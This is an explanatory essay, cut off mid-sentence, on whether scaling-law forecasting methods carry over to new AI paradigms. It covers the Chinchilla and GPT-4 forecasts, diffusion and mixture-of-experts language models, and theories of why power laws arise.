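# Forecasting new AI paradigms from small runs: whether scaling-law methods carry over

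## How a large model is forecast from small ones

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates an AI system's performance to the resources used to build it, such as computation, data or model size. Researchers find one by training several small systems, measuring their performance and fitting a curve to the results. If the curve still holds at larger scales, they can use it to predict the performance of a system that nobody has built yet. Developers rely on these forecasts because they can usually afford to train their largest models only once, and they want to know beforehand how big to make the model and roughly how well it will perform.

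The best-known scaling laws describe language models that learn to predict the next word. These models belong to one paradigm, meaning a way of building AI systems with its own training signal, architecture or source of improvement. Another paradigm may displace it. The existing scaling laws would then be of little use, but the method used to find them might still work. If it does, researchers could use small, harmless prototypes of a new kind of AI to predict what the large versions will be able to do before anyone builds them.

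### Pretraining, loss, compute and reinforcement learning

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

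Pretraining loss is a model's average error per token on text held back from training. The error on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so lower is better. A loss of 2.58 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7.6 percent for the right token, and a loss of 1.94 to about 14 percent.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and about four in the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND FLOP.

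In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use it to teach pretrained language models to solve problems through long chains of thought. This training doesn't imitate text, so it has no pretraining loss, and forecasters need another measure of performance, such as the share of problems solved or an Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses as in chess.

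### The procedure, step by step

The standard example is DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which examines how a developer should split a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. The team first trained over 400 small models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

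Each of those runs needs good settings, or the curve will reflect poor settings as well as the effect of scale. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, usually falls during training on a planned schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues found that planning the schedule for a run more than 25 percent longer than the real one made the result noticeably worse. Mismatched schedules also contributed to the disagreement between the first two language-model scaling laws over how large a model should be. Tuning matters outside language too. In high-energy physics, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) recovers a nearly equal split between model size and data once the settings scale properly.

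The next step is the IsoFLOP sweep, in which the researcher fixes one compute budget and trains several models of different sizes, each on as much text as the budget allows. At 6×10^18 FLOP, parameters times tokens must come to 10^18, so a model with 100 million parameters gets 10 billion tokens and a model with 1 billion parameters gets 1 billion. Loss is higher for very small models, which lack the capacity to use their text, and for very large ones, which are trained on too little, so plotting loss against the logarithm of model size gives a U-shaped curve. The researcher fits a parabola to the points, and its lowest point gives the best model size for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP.

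On logarithmic axes, the nine lowest points lie close to a straight line, so they approximately follow a power law, y = a·C^b. The exponent b sets how fast y changes with compute, C, and the prefactor a sets its level. Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of 0.49 for the best model size and 0.51 for the best number of tokens. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 3.1 times as large and is trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

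The parabola is only an approximation, because the true loss curve is slightly lopsided. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the sweep on noise-free data generated from a known formula. They recovered the correct exponents, but the prefactor was off by 0.3 percent when model sizes ranged from half to twice the best size, and by 4.1 percent when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. The error can be larger in real sweeps. On the published data for Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent compared with a direct fit of the whole surface. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, that would waste only 6.5 percent of the training budget, because the loss curve is flat near its minimum.

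A careful forecaster tests a fitted curve on runs that were not used to fit it, preferably larger ones, before trusting it. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a rival to the DeepMind formula, applies a strict version of this check by holding out seven runs that lie beyond the fitted grid in both model size and data. It is also useful to examine the individual errors as well as their average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the errors form a pattern, the formula may have missed a change of regime or an artifact of the training method.

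The last step is extrapolation. The extrapolation factor measures how far a forecast reaches, and is the compute of the predicted run divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated to the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. That budget, 5.76×10^23 FLOP, was about 190 times the largest in their sweep. Their analysis called for 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark, scoring 67.6 percent against 60.0 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. This confirmed that the smaller model trained on more text would do better for the same compute. It was a weaker test of the curve itself, because there were only two large runs to compare and none at intermediate scales.

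### The Chinchilla formula

A sweep finds the best split of a budget. To get the loss for any combination of size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their runs:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively, at rates set by α and β. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

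For a model with 1 billion parameters (N) trained on 20 billion tokens (D), N^0.34 is about 1,148, so limited size adds 406.4/1,148, or 0.35, to the loss. D^0.28 is about 766, so limited text adds 410.7/766, or 0.54. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. For Chinchilla, the two additions fall to 0.08 and 0.16, giving a predicted loss of 1.94. Nearly 5,000 times the compute therefore lowers the predicted loss by about 0.64, out of the 0.89 by which the smaller model exceeded the floor of 1.69.

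These constants illustrate how the formula works and should not be used to forecast a current model. They were inaccurate even in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding added more error. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

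| Constants | Model | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.69 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.82 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

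At these two sizes the predictions differ by 0.05 or less. The gap widens at larger sizes because one curve flattens at 1.69 and the other at 1.82. A curve can fit the existing runs quite well but flatten at the wrong value, and its error then grows the further it is extrapolated.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has lasted longer than the constants. But it serves only to minimize training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

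### The GPT-4 forecast

The standard example of a successful forecast is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. OpenAI could not extensively tune a model that large, so it built its methods to behave predictably across scales. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions.

One prediction was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the loss floor, to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve. The extrapolation factor was at least 10,000, compared with 190 for Chinchilla.

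The other prediction was for a more direct measure of ability, GPT-4's pass rate on problems from HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks. OpenAI forecast it from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

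The method needs every model in the fit, including the small ones, to solve each problem at least once in a large number of tries. This is its weak point as a warning system, because it excludes abilities that small models lack altogether, which a safety forecast would most need to cover. OpenAI also acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. For example, earlier models had got worse with scale on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

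Outsiders could not check the GPT-4 forecast because OpenAI withheld the model's size and compute. The open project Marin has since made a similar forecast in public. According to the model card of *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the smaller models in Marin's 2026 Delphi suite, the team registered a forecast of the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run, using 300 times less compute, and was within 0.2 percent. Below about 10^21 FLOP, test accuracy stays near chance even while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly, so Marin forecasts the probabilities first and then converts them into test scores.

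Such successful forecasts are little help in judging how wide the error bars should be. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found in a simulation that standard confidence intervals are too narrow at compute scales outside the fitted range.

### Constants, form and procedure

GPT-4 and the Delphi models were forecast from small runs of the same paradigm. The claim that "scaling laws carry over" to a new paradigm can mean three things, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

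A curve fitted to one kind of system does not predict another, because the constants differ. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that even within language modelling, a standard scaling law applies only to the training distribution it was fitted on. The ratio β/α, which determines how a developer should divide compute between model size and data, is about 0.8 in the original Chinchilla fit. Czech and colleagues list 1.56 for a model of interleaved audio and text and 1.91 for one that handles several kinds of data.

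The same type of curve, such as a power law that falls towards a floor, might carry over with new constants. This is plausible where the new system also has a loss. It cannot hold unchanged for every performance measure, because a pass rate, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent and so its curve has to level off.

It may be that only the procedure carries over. Researchers would then train and tune small models, fit a curve, check it and extrapolate afresh, using whatever formula suits the new system. There is direct evidence for this from particle physics, where *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a fit to runs of at most 3×10^18 FLOP that predicted the loss of five later models, at up to 113 times that compute, with an average error of 0.26 percent. The subject matter was new, but the system was still a neural network with a pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning is a harder case.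 *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes IsoFLOP sweeps at six compute budgets in game environments, with ten repeats of each configuration. The researchers gave each trained agent an Elo score based on play in a league. Because a higher score is better, they looked for the highest point of each fitted parabola instead of the lowest. The resulting power law fitted well in the game Starpilot and less cleanly in Craftax.

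### The optimistic argument

Some people in the industry think the pattern is already repeating. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026: "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." From observations like this one can build an argument that a new paradigm would announce itself in time:

1. Researchers have found scaling laws in one paradigm after another.
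2. The next paradigm will have one too.
3. Small runs will reveal it.
4. They will reveal it early enough for people to act.

The evidence for Premise 1 is a survey of published results, covering a range of paradigms and the fits researchers obtained in each. The survey allows for publication bias, since clean curves are easier to publish than messy ones.

The step to premise 2 is an induction from previous paradigms, so its strength depends on how much the next paradigm resembles them. Results from many neural networks trained by gradual adjustment support a forecast about another such network, but they give much less support to a forecast about a system that searches for programs or manipulates logical rules. A theory of why smooth curves arise would help by showing which features of a system they depend on.

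Premise 3 could fail even if a law exists. The small runs might be badly tuned, the method might work only on top of a large pretrained model, or the measure that scales smoothly might be only weakly related to the ability that matters. To support the premise, a law fitted to small runs in the new paradigm would have to predict the results of much larger runs that were not used in the fit, on a measure tied to real capability.

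Premise 4 depends on when somebody first fits the curve, whether outsiders see it, and how quickly developers then reach dangerous scale, the compute at which the paradigm would first yield a capability that could cause catastrophic harm. Even an accurate forecast doesn't by itself show how much lead time remains. Someone who is certain of premise 1, and gives each of the others an 80 percent chance if those before it hold, should put the chance of a timely warning by this route at about 51 percent.

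## Which AI methods have turned out to have scaling laws

Considerable evidence supports the first premise, that researchers have found scaling laws in one paradigm after another, and some of it is much older than today's language models. In most cases a familiar type of curve fitted the new system, but researchers had to measure the constants again.

### Before transformers

In the early 1990s, training a classifier on a large database took a lot of computation. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993), from AT&T Bell Laboratories, describes a way to avoid spending it on poor designs. The researchers trained each network on part of the data, fitted a curve to its error and used the curve to predict the error after training on the full set. As the number of training examples grew, the curve fell as a power law towards a floor, which is also the shape of the Chinchilla formula.

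Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu later tested the idea on a much wider range of problems. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they measured how error fell with more training data in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and found power laws in all four. According to a summary in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026), the exponent depended strongly on the task, while many changes of architecture mainly changed the prefactor.

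If a better architecture halves the prefactor, its error is half as large at every dataset size, but a tenfold increase in data still cuts the error by the same percentage as before. If better architectures generally changed only the prefactor, forecasting a new one on a familiar task would be fairly easy, since the exponent would already be known and a few small runs would be enough to estimate the prefactor. Hestness and colleagues noted that theory had yet to explain the exponents, so forecasters would still have to measure the exponent for an unfamiliar task.

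### Images and video

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, to predict images, video, image-text pairs and mathematics problems piece by piece, as a language model predicts text. In every domain the loss followed a power law plus a constant, with different values for each kind of data. The best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute in all of them. But Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of 0.49 for language when they matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The earlier agreement between domains may therefore be partly due to a shared training protocol.

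In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) studied image-labelling models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 billion images. A plain power law did not fit the share of images labelled wrongly, because the curve bent at both ends. They used E = a(C + d)^−b + c instead, where E is the error and C is compute. The constant c is a floor on the error, and d flattens the curve at very low compute, where a plain power law would predict an error above 100 percent.

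Image diffusion models learn to remove noise added to pictures, which lets them later turn pure noise into a new picture. In *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, He and colleagues (2024) trained such models with 10^17 to 6×10^18 FLOP and again found a power law between loss and compute. They used it to accurately predict the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with about 10^21 FLOP, more than 150 times the largest compute budget used in the fit. Both the form of the curve and the forecasting procedure carried over, even though the training signal was very different.

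### Mixture-of-experts

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer consists of many parallel blocks called experts. A small network, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. In the models in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), for example, each token goes to 8 of 288 experts. Such a model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token, so its total size does not determine the compute per token.

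Mixture-of-experts models don't fit the Chinchilla formula, which has only one number for model size. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) used a law with two variables, the size of the underlying dense model and the number of experts. In their fits, extra experts helped less as the model grew, which suggested that routing would stop helping at some size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the amount of training text and the size of the experts, and found that the advantage over dense models grew with scale. The first law fitted its own data well but predicted the wrong trend because all the models behind it had been trained on the same amount of text.

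*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) has a more complete formula:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ · N^γ)

N is now the total number of parameters, and S is the sparsity, a measure of how much of the model is inactive on each token. The first three terms are Chinchilla's. The fourth lets the loss floor depend on sparsity, and the fifth lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. In a dense model, S is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla form. The researchers left the models with the most active parameters out of the fit, to test whether the formula extrapolated to them. At each of five compute budgets, as sparsity increased, the best achievable loss fell, and the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones.

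This flexibility requires fitting ten constants instead of five. Other design choices still need to be accounted for, such as how to divide compute between the experts and the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. Most earlier laws held that division fixed, according to *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Small runs may also not be enough to settle some of the choices. The 8-of-288 setting comes from experiments between 10^18 and 3×10^20 FLOP, meant to support predictions at around 10^24. The researchers took the setting from published large models, not because it was best at the scale of their experiments. Someone forecasting the first large system of a new kind would have no such models to copy.

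### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are the most informative case because several teams have compared them with the established paradigm, autoregressive models, which write from left to right. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. To write, it starts with a fully hidden passage and can reveal several tokens at each step, which makes it fast. A uniform diffusion model learns from text in which random tokens have replaced some of the real ones, so it must also work out which tokens are wrong.

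In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues ran IsoFLOP sweeps on masked diffusion and autoregressive models. They concluded that masked diffusion needed about 16 times the compute to reach the same loss. Others later quoted this figure as a fixed property of the method, and it made training masked diffusion models from scratch look hopeless.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) re-examined this gap in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 models of ten designs at five compute budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, keeping most of the original training recipe. With the original scoring method, they found a compute gap of 17.8x, close to the published 16x.

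Wang and colleagues then changed only the scoring. A masked diffusion model can fill in a passage in any order, and the probability it gives to the passage depends on the order. The old score, the evidence lower bound, in effect averages over random orders and gives an upper bound on the loss. In practice, the model first reveals the token it is most confident about. Wang and colleagues followed that order and multiplied the probabilities along the way, which gives the exact likelihood of the text under the model as people use it. The new scoring lowered the multiple for the same trained models by more than a quarter, to 12.8.

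Newer designs reduced the multiple further. Block diffusion writes text in blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. With blocks of 32 tokens, the multiple was 9.6. Splitting the network into an encoder, which reads the finished text, and a decoder, which fills the gaps, lowered it to 7.8 because each training step takes less compute. Smaller blocks lowered it to 3.0.

| Study | Model | Prefactor | Exponent | Compute multiple |
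|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Autoregressive | 40.95 | −0.0618 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Masked diffusion, old scoring | 49.93 | −0.0623 | 17.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Masked diffusion, exact likelihood | 57.87 | −0.0659 | 12.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Blocks of 32 | 55.54 | −0.0654 | 9.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Blocks of 32, encoder-decoder | 47.79 | −0.0624 | 7.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Blocks of 8, encoder-decoder | 48.52 | −0.0635 | 4.6 |
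| Wang and colleagues | Blocks of 4, encoder-decoder | 45.50 | −0.0627 | 3.0 |

The lowest multiples need some care, because shrinking the blocks makes the model more like the autoregressive models it is compared with, and at one token per block it would be autoregressive. Smaller blocks also give up some of the ability to write tokens in parallel that made diffusion attractive. The multiple of 7.8 at blocks of 32 tokens is a better guide to what the newer designs have gained.

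All the exponents in the table lie between −0.062 and −0.066. Because they are so small, a modest gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in compute. At 10^20 FLOP, the fitted laws give a loss of 2.38 for the autoregressive model and 2.78 for the masked model with exact scoring, which is 17 percent higher. An autoregressive model could reach 2.78 with about a thirteenth of the compute. The prefactors differ by more than 17 percent, but a prefactor is the loss the formula gives at 1 FLOP, where no model exists, so it is safer to compare the curves at tested budgets.

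Wang and colleagues also checked their curves at 3×10^20 FLOP, three times the largest fitted budget. The autoregressive model and two diffusion designs each had a loss about 1.1 percent higher than predicted. On these curves, that small difference is equivalent to using about 16 percent less compute. The gaps between the autoregressive model and the diffusion designs were almost exactly as predicted, at 0.262 against a predicted 0.257 for one design and 0.297 against 0.294 for the other.

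The miss probably occurred because the formula had no loss floor. Refitting with a floor of 1.5 removed most of the error, but it also changed the exponents from −0.062 to −0.147 for the autoregressive model and from −0.063 to −0.131 for one of the diffusion designs. The original exponents therefore matched so closely partly because the formula lacked a floor. With a floor, the autoregressive model's loss approaches its limit somewhat faster than the diffusion design's.

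Other teams found the same general pattern with different constants. von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, tuned the learning rate and batch size at each scale, which Nie and colleagues had kept fixed. They got exponents of −0.050 for masked diffusion and −0.052 for uniform diffusion. They also estimated exponents of −0.062 for masked diffusion and −0.063 for autoregressive models from the plots in Nie and colleagues' study. The two studies' exponents for masked diffusion therefore differ by 0.012, while the exponents for the two paradigms in the earlier study differ by only 0.001, although the two studies also used different training data. The tuned curves also passed a harder test, closely predicting the loss of models trained with up to 50 times the fitted compute.

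Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to diffusion language models. Their exponents for dividing compute were very close to Chinchilla's, at 0.50 to 0.51 for model size and 0.49 to 0.50 for data. But their law recommends far more data for a model of the same size. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters should get 93.5 billion tokens, against about 20 billion for an autoregressive one. Applying the whole Chinchilla curve to diffusion models would therefore have produced models that were much too large, trained on too little text.

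The teams disagree most about the floor. Ni and colleagues put it at 2.41. Wang and colleagues found the best fit near 1.5, though values from 1.2 to 1.8 fit almost as well, and they report that the fits of von Rütte and colleagues gave a floor of about zero. These studies used different text and tokenizers, so the numbers should not match exactly, but those differences can hardly explain a range from about zero to 2.41. As with the two Chinchilla fits, the disagreement matters little within the tested budgets but a lot far above them.

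It is also unclear how well loss ranks different kinds of diffusion model. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) found that uniform diffusion needed about 23 times the compute of an autoregressive model, and a hybrid type 32 times. Yet at 1.7 billion parameters, after further training on mathematics, the uniform model solved 65.8 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while the autoregressive model solved 62.9 percent. This is weak evidence, since with 1,319 questions the difference is only about one and a half standard errors, and the autoregressive model did better on all six other benchmarks reported. Benchmark accuracy broadly followed loss among the designs of Wang and colleagues, which are more closely related to each other.

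The original study correctly found that the new paradigm had a scaling law with a slope much like the old one's. But its 16-fold estimate was specific to one design and one way of scoring, and it was too high for later designs. Forecasts of other new paradigms are likely to repeat this error, because researchers have had years to improve the established method and have only begun to improve the new one. Such errors are unsafe because they make a new paradigm look further from a given level of performance than it is.

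### Whether the record is selected

Publication bias could make this record look much better than it is. Nobody knows the real proportions, but suppose that only half of all attempts to fit a scaling law succeed, and that researchers publish 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Then 90% of published attempts would be successes, compared with 50% of all attempts.

Even if every failure were published, there would be a second problem, which is that the systems in the record are very similar. They are neural networks that learn by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each reduce an error. Most have a loss based on the probability of the right answer, and many are transformers. A diffusion language model differs from an autoregressive one in how it learns and generates text, but it may share whatever produces the smooth curve.

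The first problem has a fairly good reply. Some of the studies made predictions that could easily have failed. For example, von Rütte and colleagues made predictions at 50 times the compute of the runs they fitted. Selective publication can hide bad predictions, but it can't make a curve fitted to small runs correctly predict the result of a much larger one. Several independent teams also studied diffusion language models, using different data and training recipes. They disagreed about the constants, but all of them found that loss fell smoothly and predictably with compute. If scaling laws were mostly lucky fits, at least one of these teams should have had trouble finding that pattern.

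Some published failures help show where scaling laws stop holding. Kiefer and colleagues studied a model that forecasts 71 atmospheric variables six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding its output back in. At six hours, the total error followed a power law in compute almost perfectly. The fit was worst at around 190 to 200 hours, and extra compute improved the forecasts less as they grew longer. For some individual variables, including certain winds and humidity levels, the power law broke down at long range even where it still fit the total error reasonably well. The model was trained to reduce the six-hour error, so the law fit that error best and was weaker for the longer forecasts that people care about.

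The second problem is harder to resolve. Scaling laws have been found for performance measures that are not likelihoods, such as the labelling errors measured by Zhai and colleagues, errors in weather forecasts, and the Elo scores of game-playing agents. This suggests that a likelihood-type loss isn't essential. But all of these systems learn by gradient descent. The evidence is therefore strong enough to expect a scaling law in the next neural network trained that way, at least for the quantity it is trained to optimize, but not in a system that learns by some other means.

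## Why performance follows smooth curves at all

Whether a system that does not learn by gradient descent should follow a scaling law depends on what causes the known laws, and researchers have not agreed on a theory. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the structure of the data as a leading explanation, while *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the laws may also depend on the architecture and the training algorithm.

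A new architecture trained on the same data should have the same exponent if the power law comes from the data. If the law comes from the learner, a new kind of learner could have a different exponent or no power law at all.

### Covering a surface in finer detail

A photograph of a face contains thousands of pixel values, but most of the variation between such photographs comes from a few things, such as lighting and the angle of the head. The photographs therefore lie close to a curved surface, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the raw data. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network divides this surface into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each one. A larger network can divide the surface into smaller regions.

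The exponent follows from counting the regions. Suppose the surface is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the network cuts it into small cubes with sides of length s. That takes s^−d cubes. If each cube uses a fixed number of parameters, the number of parameters N is proportional to s^−d, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation within a cube misses only the curvature, which gives an error proportional to s². The usual losses grow as the square of a small error, so

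L ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

where L is the loss above its floor. With d = 8 the exponent is 0.5, and ten times the parameters cut this loss by about two thirds. With d = 40 the exponent is 0.1, and the same increase cuts it by only a fifth. A high dimension also makes the law last longer. Halving the size of the regions takes 2^d times the parameters, which is about a trillion times for d = 40, so the loss can fall slowly over an enormous range of model sizes.

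This account assumes that the data lie on such a surface and that the right answer varies smoothly across it. The learner has to find the surface and keep using extra capacity to divide it more finely. Two architectures that find surfaces of the same dimension should then have the same exponent.

The formula worked well when Sharma and Kaplan generated the data with a "teacher" network, which let them choose the dimension d, but it worked poorly for language. The exponent of GPT-type models implied a dimension of about 53, while direct measurement gave at least 90. This mismatch is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent when the data have extra structure. But a forecaster who measured d = 90 and used the formula would expect ten times the parameters to cut the loss by about 10 percent, when the actual reduction was about 16 percent.

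*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of training data and also tested the effect of changing the data. Merging 100 image categories into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the images than on the classification task. But the link between the exponent and the measured dimension was less clear on standard image datasets than on teacher-generated data.

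Others have since used the formula in new fields. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of about 0.54 for models of molecules, which corresponds to a dimension of about 7 or more. This result doesn't test the theory, because the dimension was inferred from the exponent.

### Learning many separate skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from the idea that knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss left after learning n skills is proportional to the total frequency of all the others. Replacing that sum with an integral gives

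L(n) ∝ n^−α / α

With α = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and these terms add up to about 1.645. Each term 1/k² lies between 1/k − 1/(k+1) and 1/(k−1) − 1/k. Summing these bounds over every k above n cancels the intermediate terms, so the terms after the nth add up to between 1/(n+1) and 1/n. As a share of the 1.645 total, 5.8 percent of the loss remains after 10 skills, 0.60 percent after 100 and 0.061 percent after 1,000. The loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill abruptly.

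If each skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss falls as N^−α. The loss falls more slowly with data because rare skills appear in few examples. If a skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the number of skills learned from D examples grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 1, the exponents are 1 for parameters and 1/2 for data.

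Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to compute whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. It learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed the predicted power laws. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, which the researchers had built in.

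The evidence from real language models is weaker. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The researchers also sorted a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from the loss curve, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. The expected slope is also doubtful, because Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that adding a floor to the loss curve of the same model family nearly doubled its exponent, which would move the expected slope to about −1.16. The test is too coarse to tell these values apart. Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

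The exponent depends on the order and speed in which a network learns skills, as well as on how often each skill appears in the data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this model with a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and spends about the same time on each, however rare it is. With α = 1 and the same data, the loss in the domino model falls in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, instead of to its square root.

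### Models simple enough to solve

Researchers can calculate the loss exactly for some very simple learners, such as linear regression and random-feature models. In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. A random-feature model first passes the inputs through a fixed, random transformation and then learns only the weights of the sum.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully solved a model of this kind in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). They described a dataset by its spectrum, which lists how much of the variation lies along each independent direction in the data. In real images and text, the strength of the i-th direction falls roughly as i^−(1+α). A model that has captured the n strongest directions misses the rest, whose total strength falls as n^−α, by the same sum as for skills. When every direction is equally strong, there is no scaling law. Bahri and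 colleagues showed that the manifold account can lead to the same sum, because smooth functions on a d-dimensional surface have a spectrum that falls at a rate set by 1/d.

How far the power law extends also depends on the learner. Maloney and colleagues found that a nonlinear transformation of the inputs could extend the power law beyond the number of raw inputs, while a linear one could not. The law also stops once the size of the model or dataset exceeds the number of directions in the data.

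In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) analysed a simplified transformer that has to infer a rule from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. They derived a separate power-law term for each of training time, width, depth and prompt length. But with long prompts, extra depth helped only if the statistics of the inputs varied from prompt to prompt. If the statistics stayed the same, one layer was enough, because the model could store them in its parameters during training.

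These results are still far from real language models, because the calculations use Gaussian data and either simplified attention or none. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists moving beyond Gaussian data as an open direction for this type of analysis.

### Data or learner

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the data account. It predicted exponents from two measurable properties of text. First, the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β. Second, the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^−γ when the model can use n earlier tokens. With P training tokens, random noise in the observed correlations is about P^(−1/2), so a model can only detect correlations up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Substituting this distance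 for n in n^−γ gives a loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

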